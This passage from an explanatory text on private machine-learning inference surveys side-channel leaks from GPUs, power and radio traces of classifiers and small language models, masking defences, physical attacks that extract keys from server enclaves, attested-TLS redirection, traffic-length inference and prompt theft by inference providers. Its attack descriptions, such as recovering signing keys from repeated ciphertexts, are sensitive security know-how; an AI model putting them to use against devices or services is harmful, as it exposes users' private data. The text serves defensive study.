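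LeftoverLocals is a GPU vulnerability that the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. A GPU has a small, fast local memory for the program it is running. Some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear this memory between programs, so an app with no special privileges could read what another had left there. On one AMD graphics card, the researchers collected about 181 megabytes for each query to a language model with seven billion weights, enough to reconstruct the model's answer accurately.

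Clearing the memory between programs fixes the problem, but users depend on the manufacturer for an update, and manufacturers didn't cover every affected device at once. Blinding would also have helped, because a design like Slalom leaves only masked numbers on the GPU. Origami stops masking partway through the network, so it would have left the values from its later layers exposed.

### Which defence stops which leak

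A defence against one of these leaks often does nothing about the others:

| Defence | Cache traces | Page traces | Repeated ciphertexts | Data left in hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy of the model | Only attacks through a shared file | No | No | No | Loading 17% slower; nearly 32% more memory with several copies |
| Data-oblivious code | Yes | Yes | No | No | About 1% for image classifiers; probably more for language models |
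| Fresh mask on every write | No | No | Yes, if the masks are wide enough | No | 2.4 to 17.5 times as long, mostly for cryptographic code |
| Hardware or firmware fix | Possible with a redesigned cache | Partial so far | Possible with counters | Yes | A new chip, or waiting for an update |

A user who trusts the operating system and worries only about other apps needs data-oblivious code and an up-to-date device. This is a modest requirement for a skin classifier, but the user can't easily tell whether an app meets it. An enclave on a hostile server also needs protection against leaks from repeated ciphertexts if its memory encryption has no counters, and this protection currently adds the most overhead.

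The user can also avoid sharing the hardware. On an old laptop that stays offline and runs only the classifier, no other app can time the cache, and a clean operating system is unlikely to monitor which memory pages the classifier uses. The laptop's power use and radio emissions would still depend on the photo.

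## What power use and radio emissions reveal

Someone nearby with the right instrument can measure a laptop's power use or radio emissions, even if the laptop is offline and runs only the classifier. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because the processor has to decrypt the photo before computing on it. MLCapsule's argument for perfect privacy fails if these measurements reveal anything about the photo.

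### Why a chip's power use depends on its data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Changing a bit charges or discharges the wire, which takes a small current. A bit that stays the same takes almost none, so the current depends on how many bits change. If an eight-bit register in the processor holds zero, loading a white pixel (255, or 11111111 in binary) changes all eight bits, while loading a pixel of brightness 1 changes only one.

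The count alone doesn't identify the pixel's brightness. For example, 200 is 11001000 in binary and 7 is 00000111, so each changes three bits. If all 256 brightnesses are equally likely, an exact count reveals about 2.5 of the pixel's eight bits. But a classifier uses each pixel many times. The first layer of VGG-16 multiplies most of the photo's numbers by 576 different weights, and each multiplication may reveal more to an attacker.

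An attacker can record the current by putting a small resistor in the chip's supply line and measuring the voltage across it. A coil held near the chip also works, because changing currents produce changing magnetic fields. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, a review of such attacks on neural networks, that the same methods of analysis apply to both kinds of recording, which engineers call traces.

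### Who could be holding the probe

People usually run a skin app on their own phone, at home, with nobody measuring the phone's power use or radio emissions. Someone who steals the phone afterwards can't recover the emissions from an earlier check, because nothing recorded them.

Some phones process photos when their owner isn't there. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who hides an antenna near a locked phone while it labels stored photos to make them searchable. A thief or a repair shop would have plenty of time to do this.

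Shared machines are more exposed. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its model. The same probe would also pick up signals that depend on the patients' scans. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, add the examples of smart cameras and drones, which strangers can often reach.

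Stealing the weights is easier in one respect, because the attacker can run the model on known inputs as often as they like. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on an Nvidia processor that used about 15 million traces, recorded over ten days. A user normally classifies a photo once, so an attacker who wants the photo gets one trace. Many of these attackers compensate by profiling, which means first recording traces of known inputs on a similar device and training a neural network to interpret them.

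### Reading the label from a trace

Liu and colleagues tried to identify a picture's class without reconstructing the picture. They placed a coil near a capacitor on the circuit board and recorded one trace per picture. For small pictures, they trained their attack on about 9,000 labelled traces and tested it on 1,000 others. The attack needed no knowledge of the classifier's weights or of how the hardware worked.

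The first target was a ZCU104, a board whose reconfigurable chip (an FPGA) was set up to run neural networks. Each test had ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The attack identified the correct class for 92.8% of handwritten digits, 89.4% of small colour photos and 64.5% of larger photos. In one test, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 80.0% after the equipment was taken down and set up again.

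The second target was a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap single-board computer running an ordinary operating system. The attack identified the class of 96.3% of small colour photos, which is surprisingly high because the classifier was right only 72.4% of the time. Gradual changes in temperature or equipment could have helped the attack if the traces were grouped by class during recording. Liu and colleagues found that the attack failed on an untrained network classifying digits, which suggests that the leak comes from the trained network's computation. However, they ran the digit tests on the FPGA, so the result doesn't establish the source of the leak on the Pi.

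They also slowed the Pi's processor to 600 MHz so that their oscilloscope could keep up, and each device ran only one classification at a time. A phone running at full speed, with other apps running, would be harder to attack.

### Rebuilding the picture

Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, reconstructed a brain scan from the power use of an experimental chip. The chip saves energy by multiplying numbers inside the memory that holds the model's weights. The attacker needs access to the chip's supply pins and has to know the size of its memory array and the order in which it processes bits, but doesn't need the weights or any training data.

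The attack targets the first layer of VGG-16, which processes the image in squares of three by three pixels. The chip processes the lowest bit of all nine pixels together, then the next bit, up to the highest. It draws more current when more of these bits are ones, so the peak current in each step gives a rough estimate of the share of ones. The attacker multiplies the eight estimates by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and adds the results. If all nine pixels have a brightness of 200, the ideal estimates are 1 for the bits worth 128, 64 and 8, and 0 for the rest, so the total is 200. If the pixels differ, the total is their average, so even a perfect measurement gives a slightly blurred image.

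Wilhelmstätter and colleagues compared the result with the original using mean structural similarity, a measure that Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published in 2004. It compares the two pictures in one small window at a time. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average brightness in the window in each picture, v₁ and v₂ the variances (how much the pixels differ from that average), and c the covariance (how far the pixels in the two pictures rise and fall together). Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

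[2m₁m₂ / (m₁² + m₂²)] × [2c / (v₁ + v₂)].

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. If both pictures have the same average brightness and a variance of 100 within a window, and their covariance there is 71, the score for that window is 0.71. The final score is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and a uniform grey rectangle scores close to 0 wherever the original has detail.

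The reconstructed scan scored 0.71 using one supply line and 0.68 using the other. A perfect measurement would have scored 0.92. These figures come from a single scan, and they don't measure whether a doctor could find a tumour in the reconstruction. But the attack doesn't use a model of what brains look like, so the structures visible in the reconstruction must come from the measurement.

In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used a generative network to reconstruct images from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running neural networks on small devices. They first profiled the chip, and the attack worked on several network architectures. This shows that the problem isn't limited to experimental chips. However, a generative network can add convincing details that weren't in the original, which makes it harder to establish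 how much of the reconstruction came from the emissions.

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) separate the information they recovered from the details their software added. They produced colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, while earlier attacks of this type had produced only small grey ones. Their sensor was a circuit on the FPGA, so the attacker needed only a share of the same chip, not physical access. They tested only the first layer of a classifier, and cloud companies currently give each FPGA to one customer at a time.

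### Reading words from a language model

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, attacked a language model with about a billion weights running on a Raspberry Pi 5. They held a coil against the underside of the board, below the processor, to pick up radio emissions. To choose each token, the model multiplies 2,048 internal numbers by a table with a row for each of its 128,256 possible tokens. The multiplication took 22.5 milliseconds at the reduced processor speed they used, and the emissions depended on the internal numbers.

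Researchers recorded 2,415 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV". An attack that chose from this list was right 97.2% of the time, and 89.0% of the time with only 250 training traces per word. When the model produced medical words outside the list, the attack often named a listed word with high confidence. These answers were wrong, but an eavesdropper could still infer from them that the conversation was about medicine.

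A second attack estimated the 2,048 internal numbers and worked out which token they would produce. It found the right token among all 128,256 for 94.3% of traces of the same 50 words. Each word always followed the same prompt, so its internal numbers were identical in every trace and the attack only had to recognise 50 fixed patterns. The 94.3% figure therefore doesn't show that the attack could read arbitrary text. For words it hadn't been trained on, the right token was among its top 100 guesses 67% of the time.

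The internal numbers also depend on everything the user has typed, so Alhalawani and colleagues trained another network to turn those numbers back into a prompt with roughly the same meaning. Training used about 2.7 million example prompts but no extra measurements, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer.

### Which results carry over to larger models

The attacks differ in what the attacker has to do or know beforehand:

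| Study | Where the attacker measures | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Coil at a capacitor on the board | Thousands of labelled traces from a similar device |
| Wilhelmstätter and colleagues | The chip's supply pins | The chip's layout and processing order |
| Pankner and colleagues | Electromagnetic emissions of the chip | A profile of the chip |
| Etim and colleagues | Sensor inside the same FPGA | The network's architecture; details of the circuit also help |
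| Alhalawani and colleagues | Coil below the processor | Labelled traces and, for the second and third attacks, the model's weights |

Before these studies, recovering exact pixels usually required much more knowledge of the model. The attacker guesses a pixel, calculates how the first layer would process it, and checks whether the trace matches. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *Poster*, recovered inputs from a single measurement, but according to Horváth and colleagues, that attack required the architecture and the weights, among other things. Simpler methods needed only the architecture but recovered little more than outlines of handwritten digits. Guessing the class required no knowledge of the model, and Horváth and colleagues did this for digits with 88.6% accuracy.

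The review by Horváth and colleagues found studies of only fully connected, convolutional and binary networks, most of them small. Alhalawani and colleagues extend the evidence to a language model, but the model is small and its weights are public. Secret weights would make their second and third attacks much harder for an outsider, although not for the provider or anyone working with it. Horváth and colleagues also note that traces are harder to read on chips that do many calculations at once.

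A deeper network doesn't necessarily hide the photo better, because the first layer has to process the pixels however many layers follow. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues attacked that layer, and Liu and colleagues also traced the leak they found to the first convolutional layer. The larger uncertainties are the hardware and the probe's distance from it. In most of these experiments, the probe was on the board or right next to it. *Kraken* (2026) covers attacks from further away, but they target the model's weights.

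### Splitting every value inside the chip

Secret sharing also works inside a single chip, where wires hold the shares instead of servers. In *Private Circuits* (2003), Ishai, Sahai and Wagner consider an attacker who can place needles on up to t wires and read their values exactly. They show how to convert any circuit into a larger one in which reading any t wires reveals nothing about the secret data.

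The chip replaces each bit with several random shares. The XOR of the shares equals the bit, which is 1 if an odd number of shares are 1 and 0 otherwise. The chip calculates with the shares without recovering the bit.

For example, when the chip adds 1 and 1 in binary, the sum bit is 0 and the carry is 1. The chip randomly splits the first 1 into the shares 0 and 1, and the second into 1 and 0.

1. The sum bit is the XOR of the two inputs. The chip combines the first shares, 0 and 1, to get 1, and the second shares, 1 and 0, to get 1. The new shares, 1 and 1, represent 0, which is correct.
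2. The carry is the product of the two inputs. The chip multiplies each share of the first input by each share of the second, which gives 0, 0, 1 and 0.
3. The chip draws a random bit, say 1, and combines the four products with it one at a time. The running result is 1, 1, 0 and 0.
4. The shares of the carry are the random bit, 1, and the final result, 0. They represent 1, which is also correct.

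Any single wire in this calculation has the same distribution whatever the inputs are, so probing one wire with a needle reveals nothing about them. For this to hold, the chip must add the random bit before it combines the first two products. Otherwise, one wire would carry the first input's first share multiplied by the whole second input. That wire would always carry 0 if the second input were 0, but would sometimes carry 1 if that input were 1.

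The general construction uses 2t + 1 shares for each bit to withstand t needles. A wire that carries a product depends on one share of each input, so a needle on it may reveal something about two shares. With t needles, the attacker learns something about at most 2t shares, and at least one remains unknown. Protection against ten needles takes 21 shares per bit, with 441 products and 210 random bits for each multiplication of two bits.

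The privacy is perfect as long as the random bits are truly random and nobody can probe the parts of the device that split the input and recombine the output. For the skin app, those parts would have to include the camera and the screen.

### When one trace mixes all the wires

A power trace shows a noisy total of the activity on all the wires, not the exact values of a few, so the guarantee for t needles doesn't cover it.

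Suppose a chip holds one bit as two shares and its power use equals the number of shares that are 1. If the bit is 0, both shares are 0 or both are 1, so the power is 0 or 2. If the bit is 1, exactly one share is 1, so the power is 1. The average is 1 in both cases, but a single exact measurement reveals the bit. If the measurements are noisy, the attacker can still compare their spread for each value of the bit.

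Noisy-leakage models describe this attacker more realistically, as someone who observes every wire but only through noise. Ishai and colleagues mention early work of this kind by Chari and others. In 2014, Alexandre Duc, Stefan Dziembowski and Sebastian Faust proved that protection against probing with needles also protects against sufficiently noisy observations.

For example, suppose the attacker can read each share correctly 60% of the time. This is equivalent to seeing the exact share with probability 20% and otherwise flipping a coin, because 20% plus half of 80% is 60%. A noisy view of every wire is therefore as good as an exact view of a random fifth of them. To learn a bit split into five shares, the attacker has to see all five exactly, which happens with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

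This privacy is only statistical, and the errors add up across bits. A colour photo of 640 by 640 pixels has about 9.8 million bits. To keep the total error below one in a million, each bit would need 19 shares, even without counting the values the classifier computes from the photo.

The example also works only with plenty of independent noise. If the attacker could read each share correctly 99% of the time, they would recover a bit split into five shares 95% of the time. If a classifier uses the same shares repeatedly, the attacker can average out some of the noise within a single trace, so the chip has to keep drawing new shares.

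### What masked accelerators cost

In *BoMaNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) present what they describe as the first neural network accelerator that masks every operation. It uses the two-share method from the example above and runs a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with weights of +1 and −1. The masked circuit takes up 5.9 times the area of the unmasked one, but each classification takes only 3.5% longer. Its adder needs 100 clock cycles to add two numbers, so the chip works on 101 sums at once. Storing these sums accounts for nearly two thirds of the extra area.

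Signals travel through a circuit at slightly different speeds. If the random bit in the example arrived late, the wire would briefly carry the value that the random bit is supposed to hide. Dubey and colleagues added small stores throughout the circuit that hold each signal until the others have arrived.

They then tested whether the average power use depended on the data. Apart from an initial phase, they found no difference in two million traces, which took a week to record. In a separate test of the basic multiplication circuit, they compared the spread of the measurements and found a clear leak, as expected in theory for two shares.

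The initial phase is the one that matters for a user's photo, because the chip loads each pixel unmasked, which is visible in the traces. The design protects the weights, and Dubey and colleagues explicitly leave input privacy out of scope.

*MaskedNet* (2019) masks the pixels by subtracting a random number from each one and processing the result and the random number separately. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports that this kind of masking leaks information through the sign of the result. If the chip subtracts a random number between 0 and 255 from each pixel without wrapping around at zero, the result is negative 21% of the time for a pixel of brightness 200, but 96% of the time for one of brightness 10. *MaskedNet*'s circuit is designed to hide this leak by balancing its power use. Dubey and colleagues report that the design leaks after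 40,000 traces, although its combined measure of area and time is only about a hundredth of that of their own design.

Some defences with lower overhead than masking make a classifier's behaviour less predictable instead. *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI* (Dubey and Aysu, 2025) describes a model trained with several interchangeable configurations that switches between them at random. In tests with 20,000 traces on the Coral Edge TPU, this reduced the leakage but didn't eliminate it. Etim and colleagues replaced pixel values with similar values that have a different number of 1s in binary. This reduced the victim's accuracy more than the attacker's, and an attacker who retrained on the altered pictures regained much of the lost accuracy.

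MACPruning, a defence from 2025, randomly skips some of the less important pixels in the first layer to stop an attacker from telling which weight the chip is using at a given moment. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, January 2026) presented an attack that defeats it. Skipping a pixel produces a shorter pattern in the trace than processing one, and important pixels produce a third pattern. The attack sorts these patterns, discards the random parts and lines up the rest. On a small microcontroller, it recovered 96% of the important weights among the first eight weights of each first-layer neuron.

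Removing the visible differences between the patterns wouldn't be enough. Casalino and colleagues argue that the underlying weakness is that the method skips only unimportant pixels, so the chip still processes the important ones every time. The method therefore protects a photo poorly, since it never skips the pixels that matter most to the diagnosis.

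## What deployed systems send off the device

Even if nobody observes the classifier while it runs, the app may later send out a message that depends on the photo. The fourth premise of MLCapsule's argument is that the app sends no such message. Many products do send data, such as usage statistics, reports that the user chooses to file, or whole requests that are too hard for the phone to process.

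### What phones and laptops offer in place of SGX

MLCapsule's prototype used SGX, which new PCs lack. Intel's datasheets list SGX as deprecated from the 11th generation of Core processors, which reached desktops in 2021, but Intel kept it in its Xeon server chips.

Other protected areas exist on consumer devices, but the makers' documents show that few of them are open to a company with a classifier to sell:

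| Device | Protected area | Can an outside developer run a classifier in it? |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone or recent Mac | Secure Enclave, a separate processor with encrypted memory | No; apps can only create and use keys there |
| Android phone | Trusty, a small operating system in Arm TrustZone | No; its programs ship with the phone |
| Newer Android phone | Protected virtual machines, isolated from Android itself | Generally only if the app came with the phone |
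| Windows 11 PC | VBS enclave, which Microsoft's hypervisor isolates from Windows | Yes |

Apple's Face ID runs a neural network on images of the owner's face in protected hardware, under the control of the Secure Enclave, but the skin company couldn't put its own network there. Microsoft's enclaves are open to outside developers, but they rely on the hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, to keep Windows out. The enclaves don't encrypt memory themselves, so they offer less protection against an owner who reads the memory with a physical probe.

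This is mainly a problem for a provider that wants to keep its weights secret, because it now has fewer places to put them on a customer's device. It can accept the risk that someone copies the weights, or keep the model on its own servers and try to keep users' inputs private there.

### What three phone features send

Now Playing, a feature of Google's Pixel phones, names the song playing in the room. The phone compares the sound with a song database it has already downloaded, so it doesn't need to send any audio. Phones do report song counts to help Google decide which songs to include in the database. Google described in 2020 how they do this through secure aggregation, in which each phone masks its counts so that the server can read only the total.

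For example, suppose two phones have agreed on the secret number 50. One has recognised a song three times and sends 3 + 50 = 53. The other has recognised it five times and sends 5 − 50 = −45. The server adds the two messages and gets 8, the correct total. In the real protocol, the phones generate their secret numbers from short keys, so each count is private only against an attacker with limited computing power. A server that controlled all the phones but one could also subtract their counts from the total to find the remaining count.

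Google Messages warns users about texts that look like scams. Google says that the model runs on the phone and that conversations stay private. But if the user reports a conversation, the phone sends the sender's details and recent messages to Google and the mobile carrier. The user chooses whether to report, but a warning makes a report more likely, so a report is also evidence that the model flagged the conversation.

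Apple's Enhanced Visual Search lets people search their photos for landmarks. A small model on the phone finds the part of a photo that might show a landmark and turns it into a list of numbers, with similar pictures producing similar lists. The phone encrypts the list with homomorphic encryption, which lets Apple's server compare it with a database of landmarks without decrypting it.

The database is too large to search in full each time, so the phone also tells the server which section to search. The choice of section depends on the photo, and the server can read it. Apple hides this choice among fake queries, using differential privacy to measure how strong the protection is, and sends everything through another company's relay so that the server doesn't see the phone's IP address. Apple turned the feature on by default, and the developer Jeff Johnson complained in December 2024 that this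 gave users no chance to decide before their phones began sending data.

### Sending harder requests to a remote enclave

Large language models don't fit on a phone, so a common compromise is to run a small model locally and send harder requests to a TEE in a data centre. Apple announced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, alongside a model of about three billion weights that ran on the phone. Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, can summarise WhatsApp messages that Meta's ordinary servers can't read. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which handles tasks such as summarising recordings made on Pixel phones.

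OpenAI may be the next company to deploy private inference. It said in November 2026 that it was testing the technology, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that these services use hardware rather than encryption alone because the computation requires readable input and weights. Homomorphic encryption avoids this requirement but isn't yet fast enough for models of this size. Apple's landmark search can use it because comparing short lists of numbers takes far less computation than running a language model.

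Suppose the skin app worked this way, with a small classifier on the phone and a larger one in a remote enclave. One request might go as follows:

1. The provider publishes the code that will run in the enclave and records its fingerprint in a public log.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. The server's hardware signs an attestation that covers both the code and the public key.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
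4. The phone encrypts the photo so that only the enclave can decrypt it. It puts a key for the reply inside the encrypted part.
5. A relay run by another company passes the message on. The relay sees the phone's internet address but not the photo, while the provider's servers receive the encrypted photo without the address.
6. The enclave decrypts the photo on the main processor, encrypts it again for the GPU, and sends it there. The GPU has its own protected memory, where it decrypts the photo and runs the classifier.
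7. The enclave encrypts the label with the reply key, sends it back and deletes the photo.

The sixth step follows one of the designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. In another, only the GPU holds the key, so the main processor passes on data it can't read. If the GPU has no enclave of its own, the designers have to attach it to the processor's enclave.

### How the guarantee changes

With a remote enclave, the provider receives an encrypted copy of the whole photo, so the privacy is computational at best. Anyone who stores the ciphertext can try to decrypt it years later if somebody finds a weakness in the encryption.

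The guarantee also depends on keys the user has never seen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that the service provider must guarantee that the hardware's root key hasn't leaked and that the hardware measures the code correctly. An attacker with a suitable signing key could write a program that copies photos, sign an attestation that names the honest program, and include their own public key. The phone's checks would succeed, and the phone would encrypt the photo with the attacker's key, so the attacker could decrypt it.

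Apple designs the server chips, operates the servers and writes the software on the phone that checks them. Google similarly controls much of its own service. NCC Group, the security firm that reviewed Private AI Compute for Google, concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. This helps protect users from a rogue employee, but much less from the company itself.

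The decision to send a request can also reveal information about the photo. Suppose that 1% of photos show a melanoma, and that the small classifier forwards 60% of those and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 photos, it forwards 60 melanomas and 495 harmless moles. An observer who sees the phone contact the larger classifier can raise their estimate of the chance of a melanoma from 1% to about 11% without decrypting anything. The relay is well placed to make this inference because it sees the user's address. The app could prevent this by forwarding every photo or none.

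### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs. Each attack uses a device placed between the processor and its memory chips, and the attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

| Attack | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 of parts, for DDR4 memory | Read enclave data on Intel SGX; made an altered virtual machine pass attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
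| WireTap | Less than $1,000, for DDR4 memory | Extracted the key that an Intel SGX server uses to sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000, for newer DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys from Intel servers, and signing keys from a program protected by AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM, by Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues, uses a small circuit board that behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. The attacker then flips a switch that makes the board redirect some memory addresses to others, so the processor reads old or misplaced ciphertext as if it were the right data. On the Intel servers tested, all enclaves share one memory encryption key, so an attacker can feed a victim's ciphertext to their own enclave, where the processor decrypts it.

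WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without changing it. They exploit the same repeating ciphertexts that Yuan and colleagues used to recover images, but to recover keys. A common signature method picks a new secret number k for each signature and calculates s = (z + r·d) / k, where d is the private key, and anyone who has the message and its signature can find z, r and s. The attacker first records the ciphertexts that known values produce, then looks for them while the server signs something, and uses the matches to work out k. The private key is then d = (s·k − z) / r.

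In a toy version that uses remainders after division by 11, suppose z = 5, r = 4, s = 8 and the attacker has found that k = 3. Then s·k is 24, which leaves a remainder of 2. Subtracting 5 gives −3, which is equivalent to 8 here, and dividing by 4 gives the key, 2.

An attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to imitate an enclave without entering the provider's data centre. This works against a phone that accepts any genuine chip, but not against one that accepts only machines on the provider's list, unless the attacker has tampered with a listed machine. TEE.fail showed that forged processor attestations also undermine the protection of Nvidia's GPUs, because the phone relies on the processor to identify the GPU in use.

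Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, which agrees with what ANSSI found in vendors' security documents. Users therefore depend on the data centre's physical security. The three attacks were on Intel and AMD servers, so they don't show that Apple's chips have the same weakness.

### A connection that ends at the wrong machine

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes another attack, which doesn't require extracting a key from the chip. The article summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that adds attestation to the encryption web browsers use, so that the client can verify that it's connected to a genuine TEE.

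The flaw is that the attestation identifies the software but not where it runs. Suppose the phone is connecting to server A, and an attacker controls a compromised machine, B. The attacker can redirect the connection, without the user noticing, so that the phone receives valid evidence about A but encrypts the photo for B.

The usual remedy is to tie the evidence to the specific connection. Sardar's team tested seven ways of doing this, and none prevented the attack. SC Media names Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems and reports that the vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, was rated high severity. Its article includes no reply from either company and mentions no theft of user data. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on such protocols.

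The finding is about attested TLS, so it may not apply to every remote TEE. In Apple's published design, for example, the phone encrypts each request directly to the keys of particular servers.

### What the length of encrypted messages reveals

Encryption hides the words in a message but not its length. Language models make this worse because they usually send an answer a few words at a time, each piece in its own packet. An eavesdropper sees packet sizes and delays that depend on the answer.

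Whisper Leak, which Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft published in November 2025, uses these patterns to guess the topic. The attacker only has to observe the user's encrypted traffic, as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can. For 28 language models, McDonald and Bar Or collected answers to many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and to unrelated questions, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by packet sizes and timing.

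For most models, the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly. A real eavesdropper has a harder task, since few people ask about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For many of the models, the attacker could still find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic without flagging any unrelated ones. The test covered only one topic. An attacker would have to train a classifier for each topic of interest, and skin cancer would be a likely choice.

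OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had added protections by the time of publication. OpenAI adds a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of the answer. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses: random padding, sending several words together, and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

A remote enclave doesn't remove this leak, because packets leave it with the same sizes and delays unless its software changes them. The skin app can fix the leak more easily, because its reply is a short label that nobody needs to read word by word. It can pad every photo and reply to a fixed length and wait a fixed time before answering.

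### Planted secrets and the companies that read them

In November 2026, an investigation showed how often people's inputs escape from ordinary cloud services. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, and his colleagues sent about two million prompts containing planted secrets, known as canary tokens. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches of providers, theft of prompts, and providers ignoring Zero Data Retention settings, which are supposed to stop them from storing a prompt after answering it.

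The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how the researchers detected the theft. They put a unique web link and unique login details in each prompt they sent. If anyone opened the link or tried the login, the researchers knew that someone had read that prompt and which company had received it.

In the largest breach, an attacker stole every planted request the researchers sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These included requests the provider had rejected before a model ran, which indicates the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. None of the three providers knew about its breach until the researchers reported it. Some of the stolen requests carried the Zero Data Retention flag, which is only an instruction to the provider and can't stop an intruder from copying data.

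Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where people resell access to models, some sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent. One seller took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, opened the links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

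OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such providers, responded to the findings in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. It removed some of the endpoints as a precaution, so 125 isn't a count of leaks. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and that it was adapting the researchers' method to run such checks itself.

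*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese company, attributed similar behaviour to its security monitoring, which had collected links from some requests and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and said it had found no sign that other parts of the prompts had reached third parties. Even by this account, its software extracted and stored parts of requests that customers had marked for no retention.

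### Which of these were failures of a TEE

Most of the leaks in the investigation provide no evidence about TEEs, because a company that can read prompts can log them without an attack. The exception is Phala, which, according to Miller, sells only TEE-based inference. Phala's incident report is on OpenRouter's list of provider notices. OpenRouter didn't name the companies it had removed, but Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of them.

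Two cases outside the Dragos investigation also came to light that month. NEAR AI reported a break-in, and a researcher known as KTibow found a flaw in the encryption that the reseller Venice offered its customers.

| Company | What went wrong | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | A server ran in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE; the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard | Prompts |
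| NEAR AI | The model-serving software inside the TEE had a flaw that let an attacker run code | Possibly requests being processed on one server on November 8 |
| Venice | The key for encrypting replies travelled outside the encrypted part of the message | Answers, to anyone who controlled Venice's servers; KTibow reported the flaw, not a theft |

None of these cases required breaking the chip's isolation or stealing its signing key. At Phala, the protection wasn't in use. A client that checked the attestation strictly should have refused to send the prompt to that server. Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

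NEAR AI's case is more worrying for users, because the TEE was running. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests in confidential mode, and explains that confidential computing doesn't protect against flaws in software inside the protected environment. The attestation correctly identified the program NEAR AI had published, but that program contained the flaw. NEAR AI fixed its servers and reported the problem to the developers of SGLang, the affected open-source software.

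Venice's flaw shows why the reply key belongs inside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server always rewrote the part of the message that carried this key. Even with the hardware working as designed, an insider could therefore have replaced the user's key with their own, read the answer and passed it on.

### The case for remote enclaves

Defenders of these services compare them with ordinary cloud services rather than with a phone that sends nothing. In an ordinary service, administrators, logging systems, resellers and intruders may all be able to read a prompt. With a working remote enclave, only the code inside it and anyone who can subvert that code or the hardware can read the prompt. The sellers in the Dragos investigation could read prompts because they received them unencrypted. If they had only been passing ciphertext to an enclave, logging would have given them only message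 sizes and times.

Public logs make it harder to change server software secretly. Apple publishes the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers and records its fingerprints in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. iPhones send requests only to servers running that published software. To serve a spying version to one user, Apple would have to publish that version too, or subvert the checks. The relay makes it hard to single out that user, because requests reach the servers without identifying the sender. Meta also uses a log of approved software, which another company keeps.

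Apple gives researchers tools to run the server software on their own Macs, and offers up to $1 million for reporting a serious remote attack. It also photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, to guard against tampering. These measures make it harder to install a device in a server unnoticed, but they don't rule out the attacks on memory.

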